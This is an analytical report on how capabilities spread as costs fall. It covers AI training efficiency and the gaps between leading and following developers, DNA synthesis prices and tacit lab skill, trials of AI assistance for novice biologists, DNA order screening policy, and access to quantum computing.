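Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Hardware converts money into computation, and algorithms convert computation into performance:

performance = algorithms(hardware(money))

Both conversions improve over time, so the same money buys better performance every year. The cost of training a model to correctly label 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

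Suppose a year's progress cuts the cost of training a given model to a quarter. A model that cost $40 million to train now costs $10 million, so more developers can afford one like it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But a developer who still has $40 million can now train a model that would have cost $160 million a year ago, which is the performance effect. Both effects occur as long as extra money still improves performance. On a graph of performance against money, progress shifts the curve to the left, and because the curve rises, performance is also higher at each level of spending.

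*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced the idea for training data. Let f(d) be the performance a system reaches with d examples, assuming more examples always help. A better method makes d examples as useful as some larger number, g(d). Performance with the same data then rises from f(d) to f(g(d)), and the system needs fewer than d examples to reach f(d). Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning with dollars in place of examples.

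In one thought experiment, a leading company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget. As training gets cheaper, the leading company is the first to afford a new ability. The smaller company can afford it later and the individual later still, but by then the leading company has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can afford. Cheaper training therefore spreads each ability without making the developers equal. In practice, the leaders' budgets have also grown. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, which widens the gap.

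### Ceilings, markets and contests

The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, software could read more than 99 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, so a richer developer had almost nothing left to gain. Sometimes the ceiling depends on how the technology is used. A device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands doesn't become more useful if it can also recognise rare words. In such cases the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up.

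Even then, followers may not catch up in the market. The first company with a good model may have built it into products people already use, as Google did when it added a chatbot to its search engine and office software. It may also have grown large enough to produce more cheaply. Tucker and colleagues add that the same improvement is worth more to a company with more customers. If better recommendations make people spend 5 per cent more time on a site, one with a billion users gains a thousand times as much as one with a million similar users.

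In direct contests, a small lead can matter a lot. A trading firm with slightly faster software than its rivals can take most of the profit from a brief price difference, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the opponent's, however good both are. Cheaper training doesn't help the follower much here, because both sides improve and the leader stays ahead.

### The argument that low-budget models catch up

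Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually cancel most of the advantage of a large budget. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls as computation rises, but by less and less:

loss = A × C^−α + L₀

C is the amount of computation, A is a constant and α is about 0.155. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody's writing is completely predictable.

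Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the first developer's effective computation grows about 3.9-fold a year and the second's 14-fold. L₀ is the same for both developers, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The two remaining terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between the losses must eventually shrink too. With these numbers, it grows for about three years before it starts to fall.

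People who only run models catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model about nine times as large each year, until they can afford the largest one available.

Their evidence from real models is thin. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test, the best models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They also doubt that their argument covers reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from its own attempts is not just learning to match a fixed body of human writing.

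### Measures without a ceiling

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revised the argument with two colleagues. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap will close depends on how one measures performance.

They prove a theorem about bounded measures, which have a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If more computation never lowers the score, and two developers' computation grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between their scores shrinks towards zero. The faster developer gets close to the highest attainable score first, but the slower one eventually reaches any amount of computation the faster one had, so its score approaches the same limit.

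When a performance measure has no maximum, the gap between leaders and followers usually persists or grows. It closes only if the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. At exactly that rate, a model would improve by one step when its computation grew from a million operations to a trillion, and the next step would take a trillion trillion. The leader would still keep a constant lead. Most unbounded measures of AI performance rise much faster.

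Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer offers almost no advantage against a human. But one chess program can keep getting stronger relative to another. Under a common model of games, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose a phone is 99 times as strong as the champion and a supercomputer is 9,999 times as strong. Ignoring draws, the phone beats the champion 99 per cent of the time and the supercomputer does so 99.99 per cent of the time, a difference of less than one percentage point. The supercomputer beats the phone 99 per cent of the time.

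Language models have a similar pair of measures, error rate and task length. If a task consists of n steps, and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can complete half the time is therefore about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length, from about 69 steps at a 1 per cent error rate to about 138 at 0.5 per cent. The gap in error rates has to close because the rate can't fall below zero, but task length has no upper limit.

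The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that mistakes are independent. In practice, agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so task length is less closely tied to error rate.

The measure that matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe a programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Once cheap models rarely make mistakes over a few hours of work, this programmer gains little from a more expensive one. A programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep noticing the difference between cheap and expensive models.

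### A worked illustration

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

- A follower spends $10 million on each training run and never raises this budget.
- A leader starts at $1 billion and spends 3.5 times as much each year.
- Both get the same efficiency gains, 1.4-fold a year from hardware and 3-fold from algorithms, or 4.2-fold in total.
- Halving the error rate takes 90 times the computation, a figure that Fogelson and colleagues derive from published research on how loss falls with computation.
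- At the start, the follower's model gets 10 per cent of steps wrong.

The leader begins with 100 times as much computation as the follower. The follower's effective computation grows 4.2-fold a year, so it reaches the leader's starting level after ln(100)/ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years. The table treats task length as inversely proportional to the error rate.

| Years | Leader's spending | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in points | Leader's task length relative to follower's |
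|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10.0% | 4.9% | 5.1 | 2.0 times |
| 2 | $12 billion | 6.4% | 2.1% | 4.3 | 3.0 times |
| 3.2 | $56 billion | 4.9% | 1.3% | 3.6 | 3.8 times |
| 5 | $525 billion | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.7 | 5.3 times |

The follower is catching up on error rate and falling behind on task length, although both columns describe the same two models.

The leader can't keep increasing its spending at this rate. After ten years, a single training run would cost $276 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. If the leader's spending stopped growing after 3.2 years, the gap in error rates would shrink by about a fifth each year, but the leader's model would still complete tasks 3.8 times as long as those the follower's model could complete. To reduce that ratio, the follower would have to increase its spending faster than the leader did.

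The time needed to catch up depends heavily on the rate of progress. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the follower would need 4.2 years to reach the leader's starting level. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, it would need 1.7 years.

In practice, followers also raise their budgets. Under the illustration's assumptions, a developer that always spends a tenth as much as the leader stays about 10 months behind if both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year. The observed lag of open-weight models is three to ten months, and copying and distillation probably explain some of the difference.

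### Is the field getting more crowded?

Rankings of existing models offer a partial check on these arguments. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent.

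Part of this could happen because more developers release models, which puts more of them near the top. But followers also seem to work on their weaknesses. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category such as mathematics or coding, its next model improved by about 4.8 points more in that category.

Raman and colleagues also prove that the gaps close if returns to investment diminish and developers keep improving most where they are furthest behind, by amounts proportional to the gap. A follower that has run out of ways to improve, or can't afford them, doesn't meet the second condition.

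The narrowing is still somewhat surprising, since the site's scores have no maximum and the leaders have quickly increased their computation. It may be happening because voters can't tell which model is stronger when both answer an everyday question well. The leaders could then be pulling ahead on long or difficult work without gaining many votes.

### Do followers get the same efficiency gains?

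In the illustration, both developers get the same gains from better algorithms, but the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that large training runs gain more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360-fold for a leading 2023 model, but less than 100-fold for small runs. At the smaller scale, algorithms may have improved less than hardware did.

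A developer that can't afford large experiments may also abandon a good idea because it looks unimpressive in small ones.

This evidence is disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the commonly cited threefold yearly gain, looked for innovations whose benefits grow with scale and found that they had a negligible effect. The higher figure from Gundlach and colleagues is also extrapolated from very small models.

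*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scale-dependent estimate as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. At these rates, the follower in the illustration needs 6.2 years to reach the leader's starting level. The gap in error rates grows from 5.1 to 5.7 points over about two years, then begins to shrink. These results are probably too pessimistic for a $10 million run, which is far larger than the experiments behind the lower rate.

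Leaders can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. To estimate what proprietary methods are worth, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They broke down each model's score on MMLU-Pro as follows:

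logit(score) = constant + b × log(computation) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures how well a company's models perform given their computation and release date. Dividing either term by b converts it into an equivalent amount of computation.

From early 2023 to late 2024, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, or about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the rate of algorithmic progress in the illustration. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so good methods don't reach everyone.

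These advantages don't all belong to the richest companies. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient developers, at about 60 times the level of small developers. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were about 10 and 9 times, but the margins of error were so wide that neither may have had any advantage. The amount of computation accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period, used about 5,000 times as much training computation as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first.

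Proprietary methods mattered most for small, cheap models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with proprietary methods contributing about as much as shared ones. A follower can therefore do much better than the illustration suggests if it has good methods, but will do worse if it lacks them.

Tuning to benchmarks may explain part of the 61-fold difference. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of how much computation the large closed models used. They left out reasoning models, which probably involve many of the recent secrets.

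Fogelson and colleagues accept that some progress depends on scale or stays secret, but argue that this only delays convergence on bounded measures. As long as some progress reaches the follower every year, its score keeps moving towards the same limit as the leader's.

### Leaders' models as researchers

In 2023 Pilz and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that leaders might one day use their own models to improve hardware and algorithms, which would increase their lead. AI companies now use models widely in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a report on Claude Mythos Preview that put the gain at about fourfold. Both figures are self-reported. The gain in results may be much smaller than the gain in activity, as with code and finished software.

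In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback would make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent, though it has been increasing.

A weaker feedback loop can still widen the gap if leaders benefit more than followers. Followers can also use AI in their research, since they can buy access to many of the best models or download slightly older ones. Leaders have the advantage of unreleased models and more chips to run them on. They can also test more of the ideas those models produce, which matters if experiments limit progress. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how large this advantage is.

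### Harms that need only a fixed level

Some harms become possible once a model reaches a certain level of capability, no matter how far ahead the best models are. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a beginner through key steps towards a biological weapon.

Suppose the leader's first model in the illustration is just capable enough for one of these. A developer with $10 million can train an equally capable model after 3.2 years. Each tenfold cut in budget adds 1.6 years, so a developer with $1 million must wait 4.8 years and one with $100,000 must wait 6.4. These waits would stay the same even if the leader later increased its budget a hundredfold or made a secret breakthrough.

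Openly releasing an AI model can greatly shorten the time followers wait for a capability, because they don't have to pay to train a model themselves. For example, about six months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to attack Firefox.

For abilities like these, export controls on chips can delay a country but probably can't stop it permanently, as long as its hardware or algorithms keep improving. Controls may preserve a lasting advantage where there is no fixed level to reach. For example, an attacker's success can depend on how many targets it can attack at once or how quickly it adapts to an active defender, and more computation may keep helping with both.

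Leaders can also use their stronger models for defence, as they did with Firefox, but this works less well where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting protein shapes may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

They therefore want leading developers to test new models for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments early enough for them to prepare. Gundlach and colleagues, in their paper on low-budget models, call this period a "governance window", because regulators have only a few companies to watch. During the same period, only those companies have these abilities, and they can use them to gain power.

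## Has cheaper DNA spread the ability to engineer organisms?

Cheaper DNA has mostly helped people who already had a laboratory and the skill to use it. Unlike a downloaded AI model, which is a finished product, purchased DNA is a set of instructions that the buyer still has to make work inside a living cell.

DNA stores those instructions as a long string of four chemical letters. Sequencing means reading the string, and synthesis means writing a new one. The letters on DNA's two strands pair up, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 base pairs, and the human genome has about 3.2 billion.

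### Reading became cheap, writing much less so

*Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the European think tank CFG, gives prices for both reading and writing DNA. Reading the first human genome had cost €2.5 billion by 2003. Reading a genome cost about €100,000 in 2010 and now costs as little as €100 to €200. The 2003 figure covers a whole international research project, so comparing it with today's price exaggerates the fall, but even since 2010 the price has dropped 500- to 1,000-fold, or by about a third each year. Writing DNA cost about €10 per base in the 1990s and costs 10 to 30 cents today.

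Rob Carlson, whose 2003 paper used the growing capacity to make DNA as a measure of biological ability, still tracks these prices. The latest update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), bases its newest sequencing figures on a machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run. Carlson found no performance figures for new commercial synthesis machines since 2008. Companies have surely improved their in-house machines but don't publish the results.

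GenScript, a large supplier, reported a price of 34 cents per base pair for whole genes in 2014, one of the few older reference points. In *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson calls this figure much too high and suspects that it counts the two strands separately, which would make the comparable price 17 cents.

BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) recorded the prices that four suppliers listed on their web pages in August 2026. Twist advertised 7 cents per base pair, Quintara 8 cents, and Bio Basic and GenScript 15 cents. Another supplier, Elegen, announced prices starting at 7 cents for linear DNA and 12 cents for plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells. The table shows the yearly fall in price that these figures imply.

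| Price in 2014 | If the 2026 price is 15 cents | If the 2026 price is 7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 34 cents, as GenScript reported | 7% a year | 12% a year |
| 17 cents, as Carlson suspects | 1% a year | 7% a year |

GenScript's own price has therefore fallen by 7 per cent a year at most, and perhaps by only 1 per cent. Even these rates may be too high, because the 2026 figures are starting prices and suppliers charge more for difficult sequences. Going by GenScript's 2014 figure, a gene became 2 to 5 times cheaper in 12 years, while a given level of AI performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year.

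Carlson (2014) explains part of the difference. By then, suppliers spent more on rent, insurance and staff than on the materials in the DNA, and they still used a decades-old chemical method. Carlson expected the price of short strands to fall little further until somebody replaced the human labour or the chemistry. Several companies now use enzymes instead of the older chemistry, and Twist makes thousands of sequences at once on a silicon chip.

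Demand for synthetic genes also differs from demand for transistors. Chip makers sell more transistors every year because each new phone or data centre needs more of them, and those sales pay for the next factory. A company that makes a drug in engineered yeast needs many versions of a gene while experimenting, but only one copy of the version that works, because the yeast copies it whenever it divides. The worldwide market for synthetic genes was only $137 million in 2014, according to a survey that GenScript commissioned. Carlson had estimated about $350 million, which is still tiny next to the chip industry.

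### The DNA is a small part of the bill

Suppose a trained technician wants bacteria to produce a human protein, such as the precursor of insulin. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten novices a task like this. It took three days if everything went well, and six of the ten failed on their first attempt. The table gives an illustrative budget for a technician who fails once and then succeeds. The DNA price is the midpoint of the 2026 market range, and all the other figures are assumptions.

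| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A gene of 1,000 base pairs at 11 cents each | $110 |
| First attempt, 24 hours of work at $50 | $1,200 |
| Second attempt, 24 hours of work at $50 | $1,200 |
| Chemicals and disposable equipment | $200 |
| Testing whether the bacteria made the protein | $200 |
| Share of the laboratory's rent and machines | $300 |
| Total | $3,210 |

The gene accounts for about 3 per cent of the total. It would have cost $340 at GenScript's 2014 price, so a two-thirds fall in the price of DNA makes the project only 7 per cent cheaper. Avoiding one failure would save five times as much. The budget excludes the cost of equipping a laboratory, so someone without one would spend far more.

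Carlson reached a similar conclusion from talking to a very large buyer of synthetic DNA. The buyer thought another tenfold fall in price would make it worthwhile to stop assembling DNA in-house. But the buyer ultimately needed DNA that worked in a particular organism, and Carlson notes that most of the cost comes from putting the DNA into the organism and testing it.

Companies that test thousands of designs with robots gain most from cheap DNA synthesis, because automation reduces the labour for each design and so makes the price of DNA matter more. These companies are usually well funded.

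### What biologists share

Many laboratories don't need to buy a new gene, because Addgene, a non-profit collection, holds more than 100,000 plasmids that scientists have deposited and sends samples to other laboratories for a modest fee. The recipient can grow more copies in bacteria, so a plasmid, like an open-weight model, costs little to copy once somebody has made it. But Addgene supplies institutions, so a hobbyist working at home can't simply place an order.

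Contracts can also limit sharing. When one university sends another a biological sample, a material-transfer agreement sets out what the recipient may do with it. The usual academic version restricts passing the sample on or using it commercially. The OpenMTA, introduced in 2018, allows both.

Students can start engineering organisms through iGEM, a competition that grew out of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. Several hundred teams a year now design and build them and contribute DNA parts to a shared registry. People without a university can join a community laboratory such as Genspace in New York, which opened in 2010 and offers classes and shared equipment. Opentrons, a company with roots in the community laboratories, released robots that move small amounts of liquid. They sold for a few thousand dollars each, when comparable machines cost tens of thousands.

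Biological design models are AI models that propose new proteins or DNA sequences. Researchers at the University of Washington let anyone download RFdiffusion, which designs protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences to match them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025 with its weights, code and training data, making it fully open source. To limit misuse, its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

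Outsiders have built impressive things with these resources. In 2006 an iGEM team from the University of Edinburgh designed bacteria that detect arsenic in drinking water. But the students had a university laboratory and experienced advisers. Turning a prototype into a product approved for use outside a laboratory also takes years of testing and regulatory review.

Engineering an organism can be hard even with money and public support. The Glowing Plant project raised about $484,000 from the public in 2013 to make plants that glow in the dark, but gave up in 2017 without delivering them. In 2024 Light Bio, a company founded by specialists in bioluminescence, began selling a glowing petunia. Both groups could order DNA, but the specialists had found a set of genes that worked much better in plants.

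Design models have let more people do the part of the work that happens on a computer. In 2024 the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio invited anyone to submit designs for a protein that would attach to a cancer-related target, and tested hundreds of entries in its own laboratory. Participants didn't need their own laboratory or synthetic DNA. Most of the tested proteins didn't attach to the target, and participants could learn this only because a company with the right equipment tested them.

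These are individual cases, and failed projects attract less attention than successful ones. But they suggest that outsiders can now design organisms and build prototypes much more easily than before, although finishing a useful product still takes professional skills and facilities.

### Is biology being de-skilled?

De-skilling means that better tools replace skills people once had to learn. The argument for it in biology is reasonable. A student today can order a gene that a researcher in the 1980s might have spent months isolating, and can use a ready-made kit where researchers once made every solution by hand. CFG cites a 2023 study that found advanced biotechnologies pass from expert laboratories to skilled non-specialists in under five years, and projected that this would take 3.5 years by 2030.

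But a skilled non-specialist has skills that a beginner lacks. Critics of the de-skilling claim argue that it focuses on access to materials and information and overlooks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes how laboratory workers acquire this skill, including a physical feel for delicate procedures, through hands-on mentoring.

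Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the fullest version of this objection. Written instructions leave out things their writers do without noticing. They also have to be adapted to each laboratory, because the water, chemicals and equipment differ. Some of the knowledge belongs to a team and is largely lost when its members separate, so a beginner can't get all of it from one expert, let alone from a document. AI advice doesn't solve the problem, because a beginner can't tell which parts are wrong.

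Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that analysts tend to look at the first stage of a long process and assume that a tool that makes that stage easier also makes the rest easier. In the insulin example, ordering the gene became cheaper and easier, but three days of laboratory work remained.

This objection can be overstated. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. A video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to hold a tool much better than a written protocol can. Much of what an expert knows may also be ordinary knowledge that nobody bothered to write down. Researchers can test how much of it a beginner can learn without a teacher.

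### Novices with AI in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were very good at answering written questions about laboratory work. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI also helps beginners with biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 people with a background in science or engineering but little knowledge of biology did programming tasks. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who couldn't.

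The largest trial of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

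The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They had safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. The first task was to practise measuring small volumes of liquid. They could then move on to the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure genetic material.

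| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, which was whether participants completed all three core tasks. It did help people keep cells alive, and the AI group succeeded at this about six days sooner. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, the estimated success rate for a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been slightly harmful or very useful.

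The trial was too small to show whether AI improved success rates, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The low success rate in both groups is more relevant to the wider question of who can engineer organisms than the difference between the groups. Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, even with free use of an expensive laboratory and all the materials they needed. A student with a teacher would surely have done better, which supports the argument about tacit knowledge. But more than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive, a task that experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which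 suggests that demonstrations convey some of what text leaves out.

Bad advice also held people back. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 used a combination of DNA pieces and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 per cent among people with a workable plan, compared with 20 per cent among everyone who requested materials.

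Participants with good plans may also have been better at laboratory work, so correcting everyone's plan might not have raised the success rate that far. But choosing the pieces required only a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A new trial with current models could well show a larger benefit.

The smaller trial, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, involved the insulin precursor. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Ten people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues also give totals after a second attempt, but these don't match their description of who succeeded. Their observations are more useful. In an early version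 of the trial, they used a model that could process images and speak, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines didn't have. The text model they finally used didn't make this mistake, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

Newer models still have trouble choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to a point where the laboratory had to make that choice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. Another expert might reasonably have chosen differently. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but lacked the judgement to apply it unprompted.

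Experienced scientists similarly report that they use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### Suppliers and regulated laboratories

Most people who want a new gene still have to order it from a company. In 2014 GenScript had about a quarter of the world market, and four or five companies competed for most of it. Buyers have more choice today, and the prices at Twist and Elegen suggest real competition. But a DNA supplier, like a company that hosts a closed AI model, sees what each customer asks for and can refuse to provide it.

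Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. They compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If an order looks worrying, they ask what it is for before deciding whether to fill it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first built a virus from synthetic DNA. Private groups developed screening software in the following years, and companies adopted it voluntarily.

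Gammack wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* as the head of a company that sells DNA. Screening orders costs money and delays them, so a supplier that doesn't screen can undercut one that does. Falling prices make this worse, because the cost of screening doesn't fall along with the cost of making the DNA.

Laboratories face their own controls. In the European Union, anyone who wants to genetically modify microorganisms must first notify the authorities of the premises they will use. Community laboratories generally work only with harmless organisms, because riskier ones require special facilities and trained staff. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes American rules from July 2026 that require institutions with federal life-science funding to review all their biological research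 for certain risks. A large university can hire people to do this, but a small institution may find it a serious burden.

### DNA machines on the bench

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's laboratory, so researchers don't have to order it from a supplier and wait for delivery. CFG says such machines could let researchers start testing a design within a day, and puts the price of one model, DNA Script's Syntax, at about $200,000. That is several times the few tens of thousands of dollars mentioned in the seminar that Suleyman and Bhaskar recount.

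At 11 cents per base pair, $200,000 would buy about 1,800 genes of 1,000 base pairs each. Few small laboratories need that many, and the owner of a machine must also pay for chemicals and maintenance. So for now, benchtop machines mainly offer speed and privacy to organisations that already spend a lot on DNA. They would widen access if they became much cheaper, or if universities and community laboratories shared them.

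Benchtop DNA synthesizers may also weaken control, depending on their design. A machine that works without connecting to its maker gives its owner the kind of independence that downloaded weights give the user of an AI model, but if it must get approval for every sequence, whoever runs the screening keeps control, even though the DNA is made on site. There are also few companies to regulate, since three manufacturers account for nearly all the growth in this market.

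### Screening rules in late 2026

The United States chose the second design when it announced a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
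- Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

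Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST has enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace those already in use, but doesn't require it.

The larger gap is that the policy doesn't apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal funding. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A similar bill is before the House of Representatives, and neither has become law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes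 an open letter in favour of such a law, signed by leading DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, expects synthetic biology to spread to almost everyone and evidently wants a check on it.

Other countries have gone less far. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Union has no binding requirement to screen orders, and its proposed Biotech Act is not yet law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may still adopt American standards to keep their American customers, even without an international treaty.

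Suppliers can screen DNA orders without making DNA hard to get. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while DNA stays cheap and easy to buy for legitimate users. A university laboratory with a known address should notice little difference. Hobbyists and new community laboratories, with no institution to vouch for them, may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate than to pay for the DNA.

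## Who can use a quantum computer?

Anyone with a laptop can write a small quantum program and test it for free. Running it on a real quantum computer may also be free, or may cost up to a few thousand dollars. But hardly anyone has done something useful on one that an ordinary computer couldn't do. Suleyman and Bhaskar's claim that "everyone gets access" to quantum computers is true for learning and small experiments, but not for useful calculations.

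An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, and *n* qubits can be in a combination of all 2^n strings of *n* bits. Measuring them gives one of these strings at random. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems.

Qubits are also fragile. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* explains that heat or vibration can easily disturb them during a calculation. Error correction spreads one qubit's worth of information over several physical qubits, so that the machine can repair a fault in one of them. Together, these physical qubits make up one logical qubit.

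### Learning to program

The main programming tools are free and open source. IBM started Qiskit, Google started Cirq, and the Canadian company Xanadu started PennyLane. With each, a user writes a circuit (a sequence of operations on qubits) in the common language Python and runs it on a simulator, which calculates what a perfect quantum computer would do.

A full simulation of n qubits stores one number for each of the 2^n possible bit strings. At 16 bytes per number, 28 qubits take about 4 GB of memory, which most laptops have, but 50 qubits take 18 million GB. Introductory courses rarely need more than a few qubits, so students can manage without a quantum computer.

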